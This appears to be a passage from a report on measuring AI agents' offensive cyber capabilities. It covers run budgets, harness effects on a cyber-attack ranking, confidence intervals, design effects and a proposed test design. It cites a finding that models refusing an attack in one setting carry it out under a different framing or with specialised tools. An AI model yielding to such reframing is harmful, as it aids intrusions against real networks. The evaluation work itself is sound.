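On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, extra submissions added 9 points without feedback and 25 with it. On the other four benchmarks in the experiment, at least two thirds of the gain appeared without feedback, so most of it came from having more chances or from corrections the agent could make by checking its own work. Even the gain on the exam may involve little learning, because the feedback was only "right" or "wrong" and may simply have kept the agent searching.

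McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten independent runs that shared no memory and each got a tenth of the tokens. On average, the ten short runs included at least one success more often than the long run succeeded. The advantage ranged from 3 points on SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, to 28 points on a medical benchmark.

This doesn't show that agents learn nothing during long runs. The harness ended a run when the agent gave nearly the same answer three times in a row, so most unsuccessful long runs stopped before using all their tokens. Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run on two of the five benchmarks. This may mean that newer models make better use of what they learn during a run.

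The researchers didn't compare long and short runs on the cyber tests. Starting afresh there would erase an agent's memory and also its access to every machine it had taken over. One long run in a cyber range could therefore beat ten short ones merely because the agent keeps that access. If an agent restarted from a saved position does just as well with its memory wiped, it needed the access rather than what it had learned.

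### A harness that changed the ranking

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American consulting firm Booz Allen, shows how much a ranking can depend on the software around the model. The firm tested 18 models for its Cyber Weapon Index, which averages a score for how well a model finds flaws in compiled programs and a score for how far it gets through an intrusion into a monitored network. Each model typed commands into an attacking machine without a tool menu or other supporting software.

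| Model | Finding flaws | Intrusion | Furthest stage reached | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | Final objective | 80 |
| Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | Final objective | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | Movement between machines | 46 |
| GLM-5.2 | 27 | 47 | Final objective | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 50 | Access to passwords | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | Initial access | 13 |

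Sonnet 5 came 15th. Booz Allen then paired Claude Sonnet with an attack harness and reports that the pairing "rivaled" Mythos, but gives no score for it. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* says software closed a 67-point gap, which is probably an overstatement. If the harness helped only with the intrusion, matching Mythos's intrusion score of 86 would raise Sonnet's index from 13 to 43, because Sonnet would still score zero for finding flaws. That would be a large jump, to fourth place, but still well below Mythos's index of 80.

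The result also doesn't show that the harness helped Sonnet adapt. The harness may have let Sonnet remember its failures, but its builders may also have written in methods that Sonnet would not have found alone. Sonnet may also have refused less often. Booz Allen says that a model may refuse an attack in one setting but carry it out when given specialised tools or a different framing. Running the harness with its memory on and off, on a model that doesn't refuse, would help separate these explanations.

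Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the finding. The Next Web reports that the firm published the index alongside a product for disrupting autonomous attacks, which the firm says cut attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests. Nobody has independently verified that figure. A threat that spreads to cheap models helps sell such a product, so the harness result needs a published score and independent replication before anyone relies on its size.

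The index still ranks models without added harnesses. In the October update, Booz Allen (2026) expanded it to 30 models, with Claude Opus 5 in first place, and marked those that refused to attack without special authorisation. The marks are useful because readers can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have done the task.

GPT-6 Astra's results with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 are better-documented evidence that harnesses affect scores. A better harness doesn't necessarily use more tokens: MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's preferred settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on those games while reducing its output. Giving two harnesses the same token budget therefore doesn't make them equivalent.

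### What 12 successes in 12 runs show

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. Its true success rate could still be below 100%, since an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would have a 28% chance of 12 successes in a row. The exact 95% interval starts at the success rate p for which an unbroken series would happen only 2.5% of the time:

p¹² = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.74

The interval therefore runs from about 74% to 100%. It would take 72 consecutive successes to raise the lower limit above 95%.

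GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes in 11 completed runs give a lower limit of about 72% on its success rate. If AISI had counted the interrupted twelfth run as a failure, the limit would fall to about 62%. Leaving that run out is reasonable because the agent didn't cause the interruption. But evaluators should set the rule for interrupted runs in advance, since a single run can shift the limit by about 10 percentage points.

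Less consistent results are even harder to interpret. Three successes in ten runs give an interval from 7% to 65%, and six in ten give one from 26% to 88%. An agent that fails all ten could still have a success rate of up to 31%. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a test built on many cyber ranges, found that agents vary a lot between runs.

Zero Energy's interval covers only repeat runs of the same model and harness on the same network. Another 100 runs would narrow it but wouldn't show how the agent would perform on a network with different passwords or a repaired router.

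### Twenty runs on two networks

Runs on one network tend to have similar results, because the agent meets the same obstacles each time. Twenty runs on two networks therefore tell us less about networks in general than one run on each of 20. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs on each network, and the correlation ρ measures how alike runs on the same network are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than runs on different networks, and 1 if they always have the same result. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would carry the same information.

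With ten runs on each of two networks and ρ = 1, the design effect is 10, so the 20 runs provide as much information as two independent observations. Even with ρ = 0.5, they provide less than four would. With one run on each of 20 networks, m is 1 and the design effect is 1, so the 20 runs count as 20 independent observations.

The study of five imitated hacking groups matches the extreme case. It reports that attackers succeeded in all ten runs on one network and in none of the ten on the other. Treating the 20 runs as independent would give a success rate of 50%, with an interval from 27% to 73%. Treating them as one success in two networks gives an interval from 1% to 99%, which better reflects what the runs show about a third network.

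Zero Energy is a single network, so evaluators can't estimate ρ from its results. Repeat runs still help check whether an agent is reliable on that network, but to find out whether it adapts to unfamiliar ones, evaluators should spend most of their money on more networks.

### Floors, ceilings and partial credit

A test has a floor effect when it is so hard that weak and moderately able agents all score near zero, and a ceiling effect when it is so easy that good and excellent agents all score near the maximum. Irregular's comparison of Astra and Sol had a ceiling effect on simulated network attacks and a floor effect on the Elite challenges.

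These effects can distort a comparison between defences. In an invented example, a new defence lowers a strong agent's success rate from 90% to 60% and a weak agent's from 5% to 0%. The weak agent's rate fell by only 5 points, but it could not have fallen any further. Similarly, an agent with a success rate near zero can show almost no generalisation gap, however much it depends on familiar surroundings.

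Partial credit helps distinguish between agents when few runs succeed. AISI counts completed steps in The Last Ones, and Booz Allen gives points for each stage of an intrusion, so a run that fails near the end scores higher than one that fails at the start. But the points depend on how the designers weight the stages. Claude Opus 4.8 got 50 points for intrusion without ever getting past the password-access stage, while GLM-5.2 got 47 although it sometimes reached the final objective. The score averages repeated runs with and without a stolen password, so an agent that reliably gets halfway can beat one that occasionally finishes.

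Counting completed steps can also obscure where adaptation happens. Suppose the first 15 steps are routine and the 16th requires an agent to work out an unfamiliar defence. A rise from 5 steps to 15 may then reflect general skill alone, while a rise from 15 to 16 may be the only sign of learning. Evaluators should therefore report how many runs reached each obstacle and what share of those got past it.

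### Comparisons with people

McFadyen and colleagues liken giving an agent a tight token budget and a single submission to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. The opposite problem arises when an agent gets more time than the people it supposedly beats.

Matching an agent's budget to a human expert's is difficult because the two differ so much in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security. If an expert costs $100 an hour, giving both the same time means paying the expert $1,540, while giving both the same money means stopping the expert after about 1 hour 40 minutes. The expert could win with equal time but lose with equal money. Equal time is the more useful comparison for a defender who wants to know how soon an attack could succeed, and equal money is more useful for estimating how many attackers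 could afford one.

The human figures are often uncertain too. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its separate cyber tasks and estimated the rest, with only a few timings for the six longest. Competition records are biased in a different way, because the first solution to a puzzle comes from the fastest of perhaps hundreds of teams. Comparing that time with an agent's median makes the agent look worse than it would against a typical competitor. A fair comparison would also give people the same starting access, instructions and tools as the agent, including any tools the harness supplies.

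### A plan for a sound test

The following design tests whether an agent learns from feedback when it faces an unfamiliar defence. An evaluator could choose different values for any of the numbers.

| Part of the test | Choice |
|---|---|
| Networks | 20, all new and private |
| Defences on each network | Standard fixed; altered fixed; altered fixed with a responding defender |
| Memory between attempts | Kept or wiped |
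| Series per combination | 4, with up to 5 attempts each |
| Budget per attempt | 50 million tokens, including notes from earlier attempts |
| Maximum number of attempts | 2,400 |

The designers alter the second defence so that the usual method fails but another route remains. They test every network with every defence, so that a difficult network doesn't make one defence look stronger than another. The evaluators restore the network and the defender to their original states before each attempt. A series of attempts counts as a success if the agent reaches the goal at least once.

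Before any agent starts, a human expert tries to solve each of the 40 versions with a fixed defence, and the designers repair or discard any that the expert can't solve. The designers also run an older model on the networks and adjust those that it always or never solves. They shouldn't use the model being tested for this, because a network that it failed by bad luck would look too hard.

In tests with the responding defender, the expert repeats this check on copies of the network saved during the attempts. The evaluators report the adaptation gain both with and without the attempts in which the expert found no route. Dropping those attempts could bias the result, because an agent without memory may repeat noisy mistakes and provoke the defender into closing more routes.

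Both memory conditions use the same model, harness and token budget. The evaluators decide in advance how to count cheating and interrupted runs. They repeat the whole experiment with a second harness to find out whether a result depends on which one is used.

The cost depends mainly on how difficult the networks are. AISI paid an average of roughly $10 per run for its 50-million-token tasks, and at that rate 2,400 attempts would cost about $24,000. At Zero Energy's $168 per run, they would cost about $400,000. The actual cost would be lower because a series can stop at its first success.

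The analysis should calculate one gain for each network and then average the 20 gains, because runs on the same network aren't independent. Suppose the average gain is 15 points, success rates are near 50%, and the true gain varies between networks with a standard deviation of 15 points. The 95% interval would then run from about 3 to 27 points, enough to conclude that memory helped. The same 2,400 attempts on only five networks would give an interval from about −8 to 38 points, which includes zero.

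The design measures the gain under each defence less precisely. With only four series per combination, the margin of error would be about 18 points either way. To show that agents learn less when a defender responds, evaluators would need either a large difference in gains or considerably more than 20 networks.
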